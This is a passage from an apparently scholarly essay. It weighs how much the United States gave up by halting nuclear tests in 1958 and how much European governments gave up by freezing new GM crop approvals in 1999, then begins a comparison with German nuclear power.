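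Their more durable argument did not depend on that guess. In April General Nathan Twining, writing on the chiefs' behalf in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, told the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, that earlier discussions had perhaps put too much emphasis on parity and supremacy. He said the armed forces needed a complete range of weapons so that they could meet any threat with suitable force. Killian's scientists compared the American arsenal with the Soviet one, but the generals compared it with the tasks they might have to carry out. A halt that preserves a lead is a small loss on the scientists' comparison but may be a large one on the generals'. Neither comparison is wrong, so the claim that Washington gave up almost nothing depends on the scientists' choice of comparison as well as on their facts.

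Some of the losses on Quarles's list were more convincing than others. A clean bomb is a hydrogen bomb that gets less of its energy from fission, which produces most of the fallout. McElroy told the National Security Council that small clean weapons were of the greatest importance because the United States had a relatively small population and needed greater firepower. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, another leading weapons physicist, had visited Eisenhower in June 1957 and then spoken to reporters about bombs that were 96 per cent pure. But according to Herken's notes, Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The two clean bombs prepared for Hardtack weighed about six and eight tons, far too heavy for the planned missiles. Neutrons from the explosion would also make the ground radioactive,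 however clean the bomb. John McCone, who replaced Lewis Strauss as chairman of the AEC in mid-1958, admitted that the clean bombs were "not field weapons", but he saw that as a reason for more tests.

The loss of peaceful explosions was still more speculative. The AEC's Project Plowshare aimed to use nuclear blasts for engineering, and Strauss and Teller had once talked of clearing the smog over Los Angeles by blowing a hole in the surrounding mountains. Strauss expected a test halt to greatly harm this work. Dulles wanted to exempt it under international supervision, but General Alfred Starbird of the AEC pointed out that the best peaceful devices used the same sensitive designs as the best weapons, so the Americans would have to reveal those designs or use old ones. Killian's office thought the whole programme could wait.

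Both sides took the danger to the laboratories seriously, and the danger depended on how long the halt would last. The Bethe panel thought that scientists who expected testing to resume would store up ideas and untested designs, but that the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly" if they believed the halt was permanent. At a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of August 1958, Dulles himself preferred a 24-month suspension to a 36-month one because it would be easier to keep people in the laboratories. McCone asked for an even shorter one.

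Strauss's testimony supports premise 1 more than anything the scientists wrote, because he opposed a halt. In January 1958 the National Security Council discussed a proposal by Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, to stop testing for two years starting that September. Strauss told the meeting that the country would still be able to "stockpile nuclear warheads for our ICBM and our IRBM missiles" (intercontinental and intermediate-range missiles). He also said that the laboratories would lose momentum but would not suffer a serious setback if tests resumed after two years (National Security Council, 1958). He was speaking of the missiles then planned, not Quarles's second generation.

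This concession applied only to a temporary halt. In a second *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, written in August, the Joint Chiefs said that any suspension would effectively be permanent, because world opinion would prevent the United States from resuming tests even if it were convinced that the Soviet Union was cheating. The stockpile would then fill with unproven weapons, and essential new systems would never get their warheads. The Joint Chiefs thought the Hardtack results showed how necessary testing was, the opposite of the lesson Killian's office had drawn.

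Quarles and the Joint Chiefs would accept a halt if it came with inspection and an end to the production of bomb material. It is hard to tell from these terms how much they expected to lose by stopping tests. The United States was ahead in bomb material and the chiefs expected that lead to vanish by 1964, so a freeze on production would have been worth having for its own sake. They also had reason to expect that the Soviet Union would refuse. Herken considered a similar bargain suggested by Strauss no more realistic than Soviet proposals for total disarmament.

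### Why the halt came two years after Eisenhower could afford it

In August 1956, Eisenhower told Strauss he thought the United States could accept a test ban, according to a Stephen Ambrose biography cited in Herken's notes. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. This is a second-hand report of one remark, and the government's public position at the time was that testing was essential to national defence unless there was an agreement with safeguards. The Soviet Union set off a nuclear device on 24 August, and Strauss complained that Moscow never gave notice of its tests, in a statement summarised with Eisenhower's in *Statement by the President Concerning Resumption of Nuclear Tests by the U.S.S.R*.

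A year later Eisenhower still wanted both to test and to keep the option of stopping. *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) records his approval of the Hardtack test series on 9 August. Twelve days later, in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (1957), he offered to suspend tests for up to two years, but only as part of a wider first step in disarmament.

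If Killian's office was right, the United States would have gained more by stopping earlier, when its lead was larger. It would have lost less by stopping in 1956 than in 1958, yet it did not stop in 1956. This is consistent with Premise 3, under which a small expected loss is necessary for a halt but not sufficient. But the military balance then cannot explain the timing, and four other things changed before August 1958.

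The advice Eisenhower received on testing changed between the summer of 1957 and the following spring. That summer, Strauss noted, Eisenhower did not want to decide on the Hardtack test series without hearing from him, and Teller and Lawrence had recently held out the hope of a clean bomb. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the alarm led Eisenhower to appoint Killian as his science adviser. Around the same time Rabi told him that Soviet hydrogen bombs had a defect that Soviet scientists seemed certain to discover if they kept testing. Correcting it would take tests that American monitors would almost certainly detect. At the January meeting Eisenhower said he was greatly concerned that the experts disagreed, with Teller doubting inspection and Rabi recommending a halt. By April one of his own committees had told him that a halt was to his country's advantage.

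Washington also removed two obstacles to a new proposal. In January Eisenhower had said that any such proposal would have to wait until the Hardtack tests were finished and Congress had changed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted what the United States could tell its allies about nuclear weapons. He said NATO might break up if testing ended before Congress changed the act. Congress passed the amendment by July, and the Pacific part of Hardtack was over by late August.

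Opinion abroad had also changed, and officials had noticed this well before the halt. In January Eisenhower agreed with Stassen that foreign opinion mattered and was growing stronger. Dulles did not want to give way to it yet. He said that changing position would briefly appease hostile opinion but would look like a Soviet victory, and that everybody was looking for signs of American weakness.

By 24 March Dulles had changed his mind. Intelligence officials expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt within days. In *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles recorded his proposal that Eisenhower make an announcement before Khrushchev did, declaring that he did not intend to test for two years after Hardtack. Strauss, Quarles and Twining strongly opposed the idea, McElroy opposed it to some extent, and the participants dropped it. Andrew Goodpaster noted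 in *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* that Strauss telephoned the next day to say that Dulles had come to agree with him.

The fourth change, the expected Soviet announcement, came a week later. On 26 April Dulles met four outside advisers on disarmament, with Strauss, Quarles and Killian present. Afterwards he recommended a conditional suspension in a State Department memorandum to Eisenhower, the source of his line that political losses outweighed the "slight military gains" from testing. The verdict was less certain than that line suggests. Dulles was reporting a consensus among the four advisers, and he warned that his summary might make the discussion sound more definite than it was. He added that he did not know whether Strauss and Quarles wholly agreed.

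Neither arsenal changed much between 24 March and 26 April. The new developments were the Soviet halt to testing and the advice of Killian's committee, which reached the government in mid-April. They came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the documents how much each contributed. But Dulles had made a similar proposal before either, which suggests that he already thought the military loss bearable.

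In August Dulles explained his reasons to officials from Defense, the AEC and the CIA. If the United States kept testing, he said, Japan and India could not stand with it, and neither would the governments likely to come to power in Britain and Germany. He argued that the danger of being "isolated, encircled and strangled" was greater than that of a massive nuclear attack, so long as the country could still retaliate. Quarles replied that "we do lose militarily", but he accepted Dulles's judgement that politically the United States could not back out after the expert talks in Geneva.

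Fear of fallout influenced these officials mainly through its effect on other people. The draft statement that Dulles had prepared for Eisenhower in March called the radiation from tests insignificant and "not dangerous to humanity". In August Killian told the meeting that radiation hazard was not the problem. So R, the value the decision-maker places on averting the harm, was small for fallout, and public alarm mattered by raising K, the cost of continuing. Campaigners did not need to persuade the State Department that strontium-90 was dangerous, because many people abroad believed it was and Dulles thought their governments would respond.

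### What London and Moscow gave up

Britain had announced its first thermonuclear tests only in June 1956, so if it stopped two years later it would have far less data of its own than the United States. In January 1958 Dulles told the National Security Council that the British would not support a halt until American law allowed them to obtain technical information in exchange for stopping their tests. This condition helps to measure what Britain expected to lose by stopping. Congress made the exchange possible by amending the Atomic Energy Act. On 3 July Eisenhower submitted an agreement for sharing classified atomic information, under which Britain could also buy an American submarine reactor with fuel for ten years. By August Dulles could report that the British were inclined to go along with a halt.

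Britain gave up little by halting its tests, because the United States shared secret information that replaced some of what those tests would have supplied. Dulles had predicted that France would take much the same position as Britain, but by August he was less sure. France did not follow, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960. A country without nuclear weapons would have given up much more by stopping than the three that already had them. Farley had counted this in favour of a halt, because a halt would hold back countries that were not yet nuclear powers.

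Moscow's losses are harder to establish because the estimates are American. Bethe's panel thought a halt would seriously impair Soviet work on megaton weapons and make it extremely difficult to develop some more powerful warheads. Killian's office saw no evidence that the Soviet Union had small battlefield weapons to match the American ones. By those estimates, Moscow lost more from the halt than Washington did, yet Moscow had asked for it.

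Vice President Richard Nixon had asked in January why the Soviets were pressing so hard for an end to tests if the United States was ahead. Dulles supposed that they had all the weapons they needed to attack the United States, while the Americans did not yet have enough for defence. Strauss said that they probably expected to test in secret and overtake an opponent who kept the agreement. Stassen thought that they feared the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that might start a war. Dulles agreed with Stassen but thought that a ban on producing bomb material would be a better way to deal with that danger. Dulles's first explanation implies that the Soviets would lose little by stopping because they already had what they needed, while Strauss's implies that they never intended to stop.

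The timing of the first Soviet halt left Moscow with even less to lose. Khrushchev stopped testing just before the Americans began their Hardtack test series, so he could either delay the American programme or condemn it.

### Renewal, and the Soviet return to testing

The United States lost few tests in the first year of its halt. At a White House conference in late August 1958, officials considered a nine-month suspension. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that the United States would seem to be pausing only until its next test series was ready in mid-1959. A full year's halt therefore delayed that series by a few months at most, provided that preparations continued.

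Washington stood to lose more by renewing the halt than by starting it, and the Defense Department objected more strongly. Eisenhower's one-year pledge was due to end on 31 October 1959, and he extended it to the end of the year. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Neil McElroy told him that one matter needed limited testing, and that delay in resolving it could have consequences "far more serious" than the tests. In another *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* that year, the Joint Chiefs called the resumption of testing "so vital to the security of the United States" that they had to restate their position. Eisenhower overruled them. These warnings have to be discounted somewhat as evidence of loss, since the chiefs had opposed a separate halt in much the same terms since the start of 1958 and had always described the danger as imminent.

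The chiefs' worries are clearer in the later *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, in which Nathan Twining told McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, that a ban would still deny the United States its complete range of weapons. But the chiefs now acknowledged that a treaty guaranteed to stop Soviet and Chinese testing as well could "theoretically" work to the relative military advantage of the United States. Killian's scientists had said something similar in 1958. The chiefs still doubted whether anyone could provide the guarantee.

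In March 1960 the Soviet Union proposed combining a treaty on larger explosions with a moratorium on underground ones too small for inspectors to identify reliably. The White House's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records McCone's objection that the Soviets could then test while the Americans could not. He called the president's willingness to accept the proposal a mistake. A Pentagon official, John Irwin, warned that Soviet scientists could extrapolate from small tests to larger weapons, and could hide bigger explosions in a large underground cavity, though at some expense.

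Eisenhower did not see how the moratorium could hurt the United States. The "only real hazard" he recognised was that the Soviets would test while his country did not, and he thought they would run a great risk of detection. American scientists were continuing experiments short of weapons tests, and workers were preparing tunnels so that the United States could respond to a violation. Eisenhower wanted the moratorium to last one year, would accept two, rejected the Soviet suggestion of four or five, and refused to commit his successor except by treaty. He thus expected the United States to lose little by stopping tests, provided that the halt was short, the Soviets observed it too and he could end it.

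The Soviet Union instead ended the moratorium openly. In December 1957 American intelligence had estimated that if Moscow badly needed to test and faced a fairly high risk of detection, it would probably denounce a moratorium and blame the West rather than cheat. This is roughly what happened in August 1961. The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 explosions in about two months, including one of around 50 megatons, the largest ever. Whatever Moscow had expected to lose by stopping in 1958, by 1961 it preferred being condemned for testing to continuing the moratorium.

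McCone's fear had partly come true, because the Soviets had a large series ready and chose when to begin, while the Americans started with small underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had been half right about the escape clause, since the United States did not use its freedom to test until the Soviet Union broke the halt, but then tested within weeks.

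## What European governments gave up by blocking new GM crops

Premise 2, the claim that European governments gave up little by halting GM approvals, depends on the assumption that Europe had little GM industry to protect. European farmers grew almost no GM crops in June 1999, when five governments declared that they would block new approvals, but Europe was one of the two main bases for the companies developing the technology.

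### Fields and companies in 1999

According to ISAAA (2000), which promotes GM crops, farmers worldwide planted 39.9 million hectares of them in 1999, up from 1.7 million in 1996. The United States had 72 per cent of the area, Argentina 17 per cent and Canada 10 per cent. In the European Union, Spanish farmers planted about 30,000 hectares, French farmers 1,000 to 2,000 and Portuguese farmers about 1,000, all of it maize. Together they planted less than 0.1 per cent of the world total.

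The choice of crops explains part of this. Soya and cotton made up 63 per cent of the world's GM area, and European farmers grow little of either. Maize and oilseed rape, which they do grow widely, made up nearly all the rest. Even without a freeze, European farmers would therefore have had less use for the best-selling GM crops than farmers in North and South America.

The companies were more evenly spread between the United States and Europe. RAFI (1999), a campaign group critical of the industry, named five that accounted for virtually all GM seed. Monsanto and DuPont were American, Novartis was Swiss, AstraZeneca was British and Swedish, and Aventis was French and German. Aventis was formed by the merger of Rhône-Poulenc and Hoechst, the main owner of the crop company AgrEvo. By RAFI's count, the same five had 60 per cent of the world's pesticide sales and 23 per cent of its commercial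 seed sales. GM seed was still a much smaller business than pesticides, with worldwide sales of a little over $2 billion in 1999 against roughly $30 billion.

### The case that GM seed was an American product

Zilberman and colleagues explain Europe's restrictive policy largely by who stood to gain and lose. Maize that makes its own insecticide needs less spraying, so seed companies gain some of the sales that pesticide makers lose. In research they cite, sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10 per cent around 2000, and farmers spent the money on GM seed instead. Most of the companies selling that seed were American, they write, and many of the chemical companies losing sales were European. The US government therefore had an export industry to promote, while European governments had reason to worry about their pesticide exports.

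People tend to fight harder against a loss than for a gain of the same size. Zilberman and colleagues suggest that this tendency may have led European chemical companies to support regulation, at least until they could catch up with the Americans.

Zilberman and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate by the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, that biotechnology companies captured 20 to 70 per cent of the gains from GM crops, farmers 5 to 25 per cent and consumers 10 to 40 per cent. If the companies were mostly American, much of the benefit of growing GM crops in Europe would have left Europe anyway. Food prices would have fallen a little, but few shoppers would have noticed, because raw crops are a small part of household spending.

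On this account, F in the inequality (the gain forgone) was small for Europe, and S (the part that substitutes preserve) was large, because the old pesticides still worked. The account also implies that some powerful companies had a reason to welcome the halt.

Graff and colleagues argue that governments came to regulate GM crops as they regulate pesticides, with long and expensive approvals, rather than as they had traditionally regulated seed. Large companies can afford these approvals but small newcomers cannot, so Graff and colleagues think established suppliers benefit from public suspicion of the technology, which keeps the rules strict and the newcomers out. They also report that Europeans had produced relatively few inventions in the agricultural life sciences, so few companies inside Europe had a reason to press for wider patents on GM plants.

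### Vogel's case against the economic explanation

Early in the freeze, the political scientist David Vogel rejected the explanation that European authorities had delayed approvals to give their own companies time to catch up, because he found no evidence for it. He wrote that most innovations in GM crops had come from companies based in Europe, such as Novartis, Rhône-Poulenc, AgrEvo and Zeneca, the crop business of AstraZeneca. These companies could sell GM products in the United States but had the same trouble as Monsanto selling them in Europe. From the start they had wanted the least restrictive law possible, and they had opposed compulsory labels. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, often worried publicly that strict rules were damaging European biotechnology. Vogel concluded that the opportunity cost to European producers, meaning what they could have earned under other rules,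 was substantial.

He found no better support for the idea that the freeze protected farmers. If farm interests had driven policy, France should have led the opposition to GM crops. Instead, Alain Juppé's conservative government had been one of the crops' strongest supporters, and in 1996 it approved the sale of an insect-resistant maize with the backing of the seed industry and the main farmers' union. In Britain, too, large farming and industrial interests favoured GM seed. The big farm associations supported compulsory labels only because shoppers were refusing unlabelled GM food.

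The freeze also did not protect European farmers from foreign competition, since Europe grew nearly all the maize it needed and almost no soya. Restricting imports of either crop could only make animal feed more expensive for the farmers who bought it. Vogel saw a precedent in the European ban on giving growth hormones to cattle, which took full effect in 1989. Several governments had opposed that ban on behalf of their farmers, as had the European companies that made the hormones.

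His own explanation is that Europeans had become less willing to accept technological risks in general. Green parties had entered governments, and changes to the EU's treaties had given more power to the European Parliament, where consumer and environmental groups had influence. Above all, the authorities had lost the public's trust over mad cow disease. The British government had insisted for years that beef was safe and then, in 1996, announced ten human cases of a fatal brain disease that were probably linked to infected cattle. The first American GM soya reached European ports later that year. On this account, governments blocked new GM crops because K, the cost that public anger imposed on them, and R, the value they placed on avoiding harm, had both risen, so the freeze could have happened even if they gave up a lot by it.

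### What the evidence supports in each account

The leading sellers of GM seed were largely the same companies that sold pesticides, which counts against the idea that chemical firms wanted the freeze. Zilberman and colleagues themselves name Novartis among the champions of GM crops. They name no European company that lobbied for the freeze, and their claim about motive is a conjecture.

The same overlap supports a weaker version of their account. A company with two products loses less when a government blocks one of them, because customers keep buying the other. At 1999 prices, the pesticide business of the five leading companies was worth roughly nine times the entire GM seed market. Novartis or Aventis could therefore sincerely oppose the freeze and still survive it comfortably. Monsanto was more exposed because it had bought seed companies around the world to sell its GM traits. The European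 firms may have lobbied less fiercely as a result, though nobody has measured that.

The two accounts differ on who invented the technology. Vogel credits companies based in Europe with most of the innovations, while Graff and colleagues describe a shortage of European inventors. Both could be right if European companies did much of their research in America, but neither account includes a count that would settle the question.

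Vogel is convincing about what companies and farm unions wanted. He is less convincing about how much was lost, because he gives no figure for the substantial loss to producers, and their loss was not necessarily a loss to ministers. Of the five governments that blocked approvals, only the French one had a leading GM company at home. Germany, where AgrEvo was based, and Spain, which grew most of Europe's GM maize, signed a milder declaration that promised great caution. Britain joined neither group. The governments with more to lose mostly stayed out of the blocking group, as premise 2 would predict.

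France's decision is harder to explain, because its government probably accepted a larger loss than the other four did. France had Rhône-Poulenc and the largest farm sector in the EU, and its government had recently supported the technology, formally clearing GM maize from Novartis, AgrEvo and Monsanto in 1998. But Lionel Jospin's Socialists had governed since 1997 in coalition with the Greens, whom they needed to keep as partners. The Green environment minister, Dominique Voynet, refused to give the written consent that two GM products still needed. France joined the blocking group a year after clearing the maize.

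Switzerland, which is outside the EU, halted the growing of GM crops even though it is home to a large company that sells them. In June 1998 Swiss voters rejected a sweeping ban on genetic engineering, which Novartis had opposed. By 2005 the crop businesses of Novartis and AstraZeneca had become Syngenta, one of the largest companies in the field, but that year voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. The Swiss parliament has renewed it ever since. The moratorium cost Syngenta very little because it exempts research and the company earns nearly all its money abroad. For premise 2, the size of the home market for GM seed may therefore matter more than the nationality of the company.

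### Soya, maize and medicines

European governments also limited what they gave up by leaving most uses of the technology alone. By 2000 the EU had issued eighteen licences for GM products, nine of them for crops, and the freeze did not cancel them. Spanish farmers kept sowing GM maize. Laboratories could keep working, and drug companies could keep using modified bacteria to make insulin and other medicines. Zilberman and colleagues estimate that 40 to 45 per cent of new drugs involve some genetic modification.

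Animal feed was the most important exemption. Between 1995 and 1999 the EU produced 6 to 12 per cent of the soybeans it used, and it had no other protein source on the scale of soy for its pigs, poultry and cattle. About 80 per cent of the soybeans it imported from the United States went into feed. The EU had approved imports of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soya in 1996, and governments left that approval in place when they blocked new ones in 1999. They never required shops to label meat, milk or eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed, so shoppers had little occasion to think about it.

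Tagliabue (2016), in *The EU legislation on “GMOs” between nonsense and protectionism*, calls it a paradox that Europe all but bans the growing of GM crops yet imports enormous quantities of them. The policy makes sense given what each ban would have cost farmers. Banning GM soya would have immediately raised the largest expense of livestock farmers, who are well organised, whereas banning new GM seed took away something that few European farmers had ever used. Faced with the same technology and the same anxious public, governments blocked only the use they could do without, which is the best evidence for premise 2.

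The comparison between food and feed is not conclusive, because the pressure differed too. Campaigners could show shoppers a tin of GM tomato paste, but shoppers did not see the soya fed to pigs. K was therefore probably lower for feed than for food, and governments might have left feed alone for that reason even if a substitute had been available.

Some of the remaining cost fell on foreigners. The American share of Europe's maize imports dropped from 86 per cent in 1995 to 12 per cent in 1999, largely because American regulators had approved eleven GM varieties and the EU only four. American growers lost about $200 million a year in sales. Their soya exports to Europe also fell, from $2.6 billion to $1 billion, but the US Department of Agriculture blamed most of the decline between 1997 and 1998 on cheaper soya from Argentina, much of which was also GM.

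Zilberman and colleagues think that developing countries, above all in Africa, bear most of the burden of today's restrictive rules. They estimate that delays to GM wheat, rice and maize in the countries that don't allow them cost the world between $50 billion and $97 billion a year, mostly in higher food prices. That is far more than any estimate for Europe, but much less certain. When they wrote, no country's farmers grew GM wheat or rice commercially on any scale, so the estimate depends on gains nobody had yet observed. It also covers decisions by many governments outside Europe. Even if the figure is right, African consumers had no vote in the EU's Council of Ministers, and their losses were not part of the ministers' own cost of restraint.

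### Estimates of the loss to farmers and research

Matty Demont and two colleagues published the most careful early estimate in 2004. They asked whether the freeze was justified for one crop, sugar beet that tolerates a weedkiller. Approving such a crop may do irreversible harm, for instance if its genes spread to wild beet, whereas a government that waits can always approve it later. They therefore used real options analysis, a method from finance for valuing the freedom to delay a decision. Under this method, a regulator should approve the crop only if the expected gains exceed the possible irreversible harm by a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

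"Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet: the one euro question" found that the EU was forgoing about €169 million a year by not growing herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. It also found that the freeze was still the right decision if the average household would pay about €1 a year or more to avoid the crop's irreversible harm. The EU was spending more than €40 billion a year on farm subsidies at the time.

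In 2011, Julian Park and colleagues made a broader estimate of how much more farmers would earn if they grew GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever pests, weeds or other conditions on the farm made it worthwhile. They put the gain at between €443 million and €929 million a year, which is a real sum for those farmers but small when spread over the whole EU.

The loss looks larger if one counts crops that did not yet exist. *Plant Biotechnology potential impact for improving pest management in European agriculture*, a study written during the moratorium, reviews European farming crop by crop and includes herbicide-tolerant wheat, insect-resistant rice and virus-resistant citrus trees, which farmers were not yet growing commercially. Whether Europe lost anything by forgoing them depends on whether companies would have brought them to market.

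All these calculations tend to overstate what farmers lost, because they assume the harvest would have sold at the usual price. In 1999 many European food companies were refusing GM ingredients, so a farmer growing GM sugar beet might have earned less than one growing conventional beet.

Losses to research are harder to measure in money. A survey for the European Commission's research centre, published in 2003, found that applications for GM field trials in the EU had fallen by about three quarters since 1998. Nearly two fifths of the companies and institutes that replied had cancelled a GM research project in the previous four years. The main reasons they gave were the unclear legal position and doubts about whether anyone would buy the result, so some of those projects would have ended even without the freeze. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology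 business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops meant only for Europe.

Vogel's claim about opportunity cost looks stronger with this evidence, since Europe did lose much of a research industry in which it had been strong. But most of the loss came years after June 1999. A minister who expects to be out of office by then has little reason to count it, and when the losses came, the companies that might have complained had moved their laboratories elsewhere. As the industry moves away, later governments give up less by continuing to restrict it.

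That may help to explain why so little changed when the freeze ended in 2004. Moschini (2008) reports in *Biotechnology and the Development of Food Markets* that in 2007 EU farmers grew only one type of GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. It covered about 1 per cent of the EU's maize land, mostly in Spain. Governments kept voting on new applications, but they reached the required majority only once in more than a hundred ballots, and the Commission had to decide the rest. Czech farmers grew some GM maize from 2005 but stopped because of the paperwork, according to iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*.

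Zilberman and colleagues favour another explanation, taken from the economist Johan Swinnen and his co-authors. A food scare leads to strict rules, and farmers and shoppers adjust to the rules and then resist any change, even after the scare has passed. Either explanation can account for a halt that outlasts the conditions that produced it, and both may have been at work.

### The WTO case

Governments can also lose from a halt if other countries retaliate. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Europe was illegally keeping out their crops. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, causing "undue delay" in breach of the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health. It also ruled against six governments that had banned crops already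 approved by the EU, because they had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

The ruling had few consequences for European governments. The Commission had started approving GM products again two years earlier, so there was no general freeze left to lift, and the EU did not appeal. Canada and Argentina settled in 2009 and 2010. In 2008 the United States asked for the right to retaliate, but it then suspended the request and never imposed tariffs over GM crops.

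Ministers could not have known this in 1999, but they had a recent example of what could follow from defying a WTO ruling. The WTO had ruled against the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the EU had refused to lift it, and in the summer of 1999 the United States imposed punitive tariffs on roughly $100 million of European goods a year. A similar penalty for blocking GM crops would have been a nuisance to a few exporters but would hardly have changed the French or Italian government's decision.

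### The same technology in the United States

American regulators decided in the 1980s that existing laws were enough for GM crops and that they should judge a plant by its characteristics, not by the method used to make it. The US Department of Agriculture had cleared fifty GM crops by the time the EU had licensed nine. In 1999 American farmers sowed GM varieties on half of their soya land and a third of their maize land, according to ISAAA. Farmland area cannot explain the gap in GM acreage that Harrison noted, since the United States has only about 1.4 times as much cropland as the EU, according to The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*.

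American opponents of GM crops also campaigned. In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that insect-resistant maize could kill the caterpillars of the monarch butterfly, and campaigners quickly made the butterfly their symbol. Members of Congress introduced bills to require labels, which 81 per cent of Americans favoured in a poll that January. The Food and Drug Administration held hearings around the country. The federal government imposed no halt, and it did not require labels nationally for many years.

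Zilberman and colleagues attribute the absence of a similar halt in the United States to the strength of the technology's supporters there. The companies, the farm lobby and consumers accustomed to cheap food together outweighed the environmental groups. Farmers mattered most because so many of them were using the seed by 1999. A halt on growing it would have taken away benefits that hundreds of thousands of them knew from experience, whereas few European farmers had ever tried it.

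But the comparison does not isolate the cost of restraint, because the pressure was also weaker in the United States. In August 1999 only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food, and the country had suffered nothing like mad cow disease. Scholars disagree about whether Americans were less worried to begin with. Graff and colleagues cite research that found similar attitudes on the two continents at first, and infer that company interests helped to drive them apart. Vogel cites a 1995 survey in which 21 per cent of American consumers called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, against 57 per cent in Germany and 85 per cent in Sweden. The surveys asked different questions, so both findings may be accurate. If Vogel's is the better guide, American governments faced both a lower K and a higher cost of restraint, and either could explain why they did not stop.

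Wheat makes a cleaner test because the country and the technology stay the same. In the early 2000s Monsanto had a herbicide-tolerant wheat almost ready for sale. It stopped developing the wheat in 2004 under pressure from American and Canadian growers, who feared that foreign buyers would reject their exports (Moschini gives a brief account). Zilberman and colleagues report that some wheat farmers also expected larger harvests to push down the price. North American farmers had taken up GM soya and maize faster than almost any earlier invention, but they helped to halt GM wheat once it threatened their sales. The wheat was not yet on the market, so nobody had to give up anything already in use.

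### New genomic techniques

If European governments could block GM crops because they gave up little by doing so, their restraint should loosen when the expected benefits rise. The EU has recently loosened its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, which mostly alter a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The best known is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on GM organisms covered these plants. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on lighter rules in December 2025, and the Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. The regulation took effect on 16 July, but most of it will apply only from July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

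The new law sorts these plants into two classes. NGT-1 plants have no more than 20 genetic changes, of kinds that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have checked this, farmers can grow them much like any other variety, though seed bags must be labelled. All other edited plants, called NGT-2, stay under the strict GM rules, and governments may still ban their cultivation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

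Supporters mainly cited the law's expected benefits. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents less dependence on imports and better competitiveness as gains for farmers. WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) reports that Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the Parliament, spoke of food security and crops that need fewer pesticides. Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, backed the law, as did seed companies and food manufacturers.

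Jan Doležal, president of the Czech Agrarian Chamber, told iDNES.cz that farmers face more drought, disease and pests while EU restrictions leave them fewer products to protect their plants. In 1999 the old pesticides had made it easy to do without GM seed. As the EU restricts more of those pesticides, they become a weaker substitute for new varieties, and farmers lose more when the varieties are refused.

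The perceived danger fell at the same time. Defenders of the law stressed that many edited plants contain no foreign DNA. The EU's food safety authority had concluded that NGT-1 plants pose no greater risk than conventional ones. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) quotes Detlef Weigel, a biologist at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, as saying there is no convincing scientific reason to treat them as classic GM crops, but adds that not all scientists agree. Environmental groups, organic growers and some small farmers' organisations opposed the change, objecting to the patents and to the power of a few large companies, as campaigners had in the 1990s.

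At the Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter the lighter class, however small the genetic change. Nearly all the GM crops of 1999 had at least one of these traits, which have the best-documented gains for farmers. Legislators would have had little reason to exclude them if they were responding only to higher expected benefits. They also left in place the rules for conventional GM crops, including any that might resist drought. Restraint probably meant giving up more than it once had, but legislators relaxed it only for plants that also seemed less alarming than the old GM crops.

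The reform's limits suggest the same. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that organic farmers are still barred from using edited plants, and that the EU has created no comparable route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

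## Costly and cheap halts in other technologies

Premise 3 is the claim that campaigns win halts only where the decision-maker gives up little by showing restraint. It covers every halt that a campaign has won, so we can also test it against halts of technologies other than bombs and crops.

### What would refute a claim of necessity

Premise 3 predicts the American failure to halt GM crops, and only a costly halt won by a campaign can refute the premise, so it is reasonable to look at successes. But the argument rests on only two, which people remember because they succeeded. If three in ten of the halts that campaigns win were costly, premise 3 would be false, yet two successes picked at random would still have a 49 per cent chance of both being cheap. It would take nine cheap successes in a row to bring the chance of such a run below 5 per cent, and 29 if only one in ten were costly. Famous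 cases are not random picks, so the two successes are even weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

Four other technologies can also be compared by what stopped, who expected to lose and how much, and how far a campaign was responsible.

### German nuclear power

At the start of 2011 Germany had 17 nuclear reactors, which supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. Protesters had opposed new reactor sites since the 1970s, and the Green party grew out of that movement. The Greens entered government with the Social Democrats in 1998. Their coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a gradual shutdown of the old ones, which became law in 2002. In the autumn of 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by 8 years and the other ten by 14 years.

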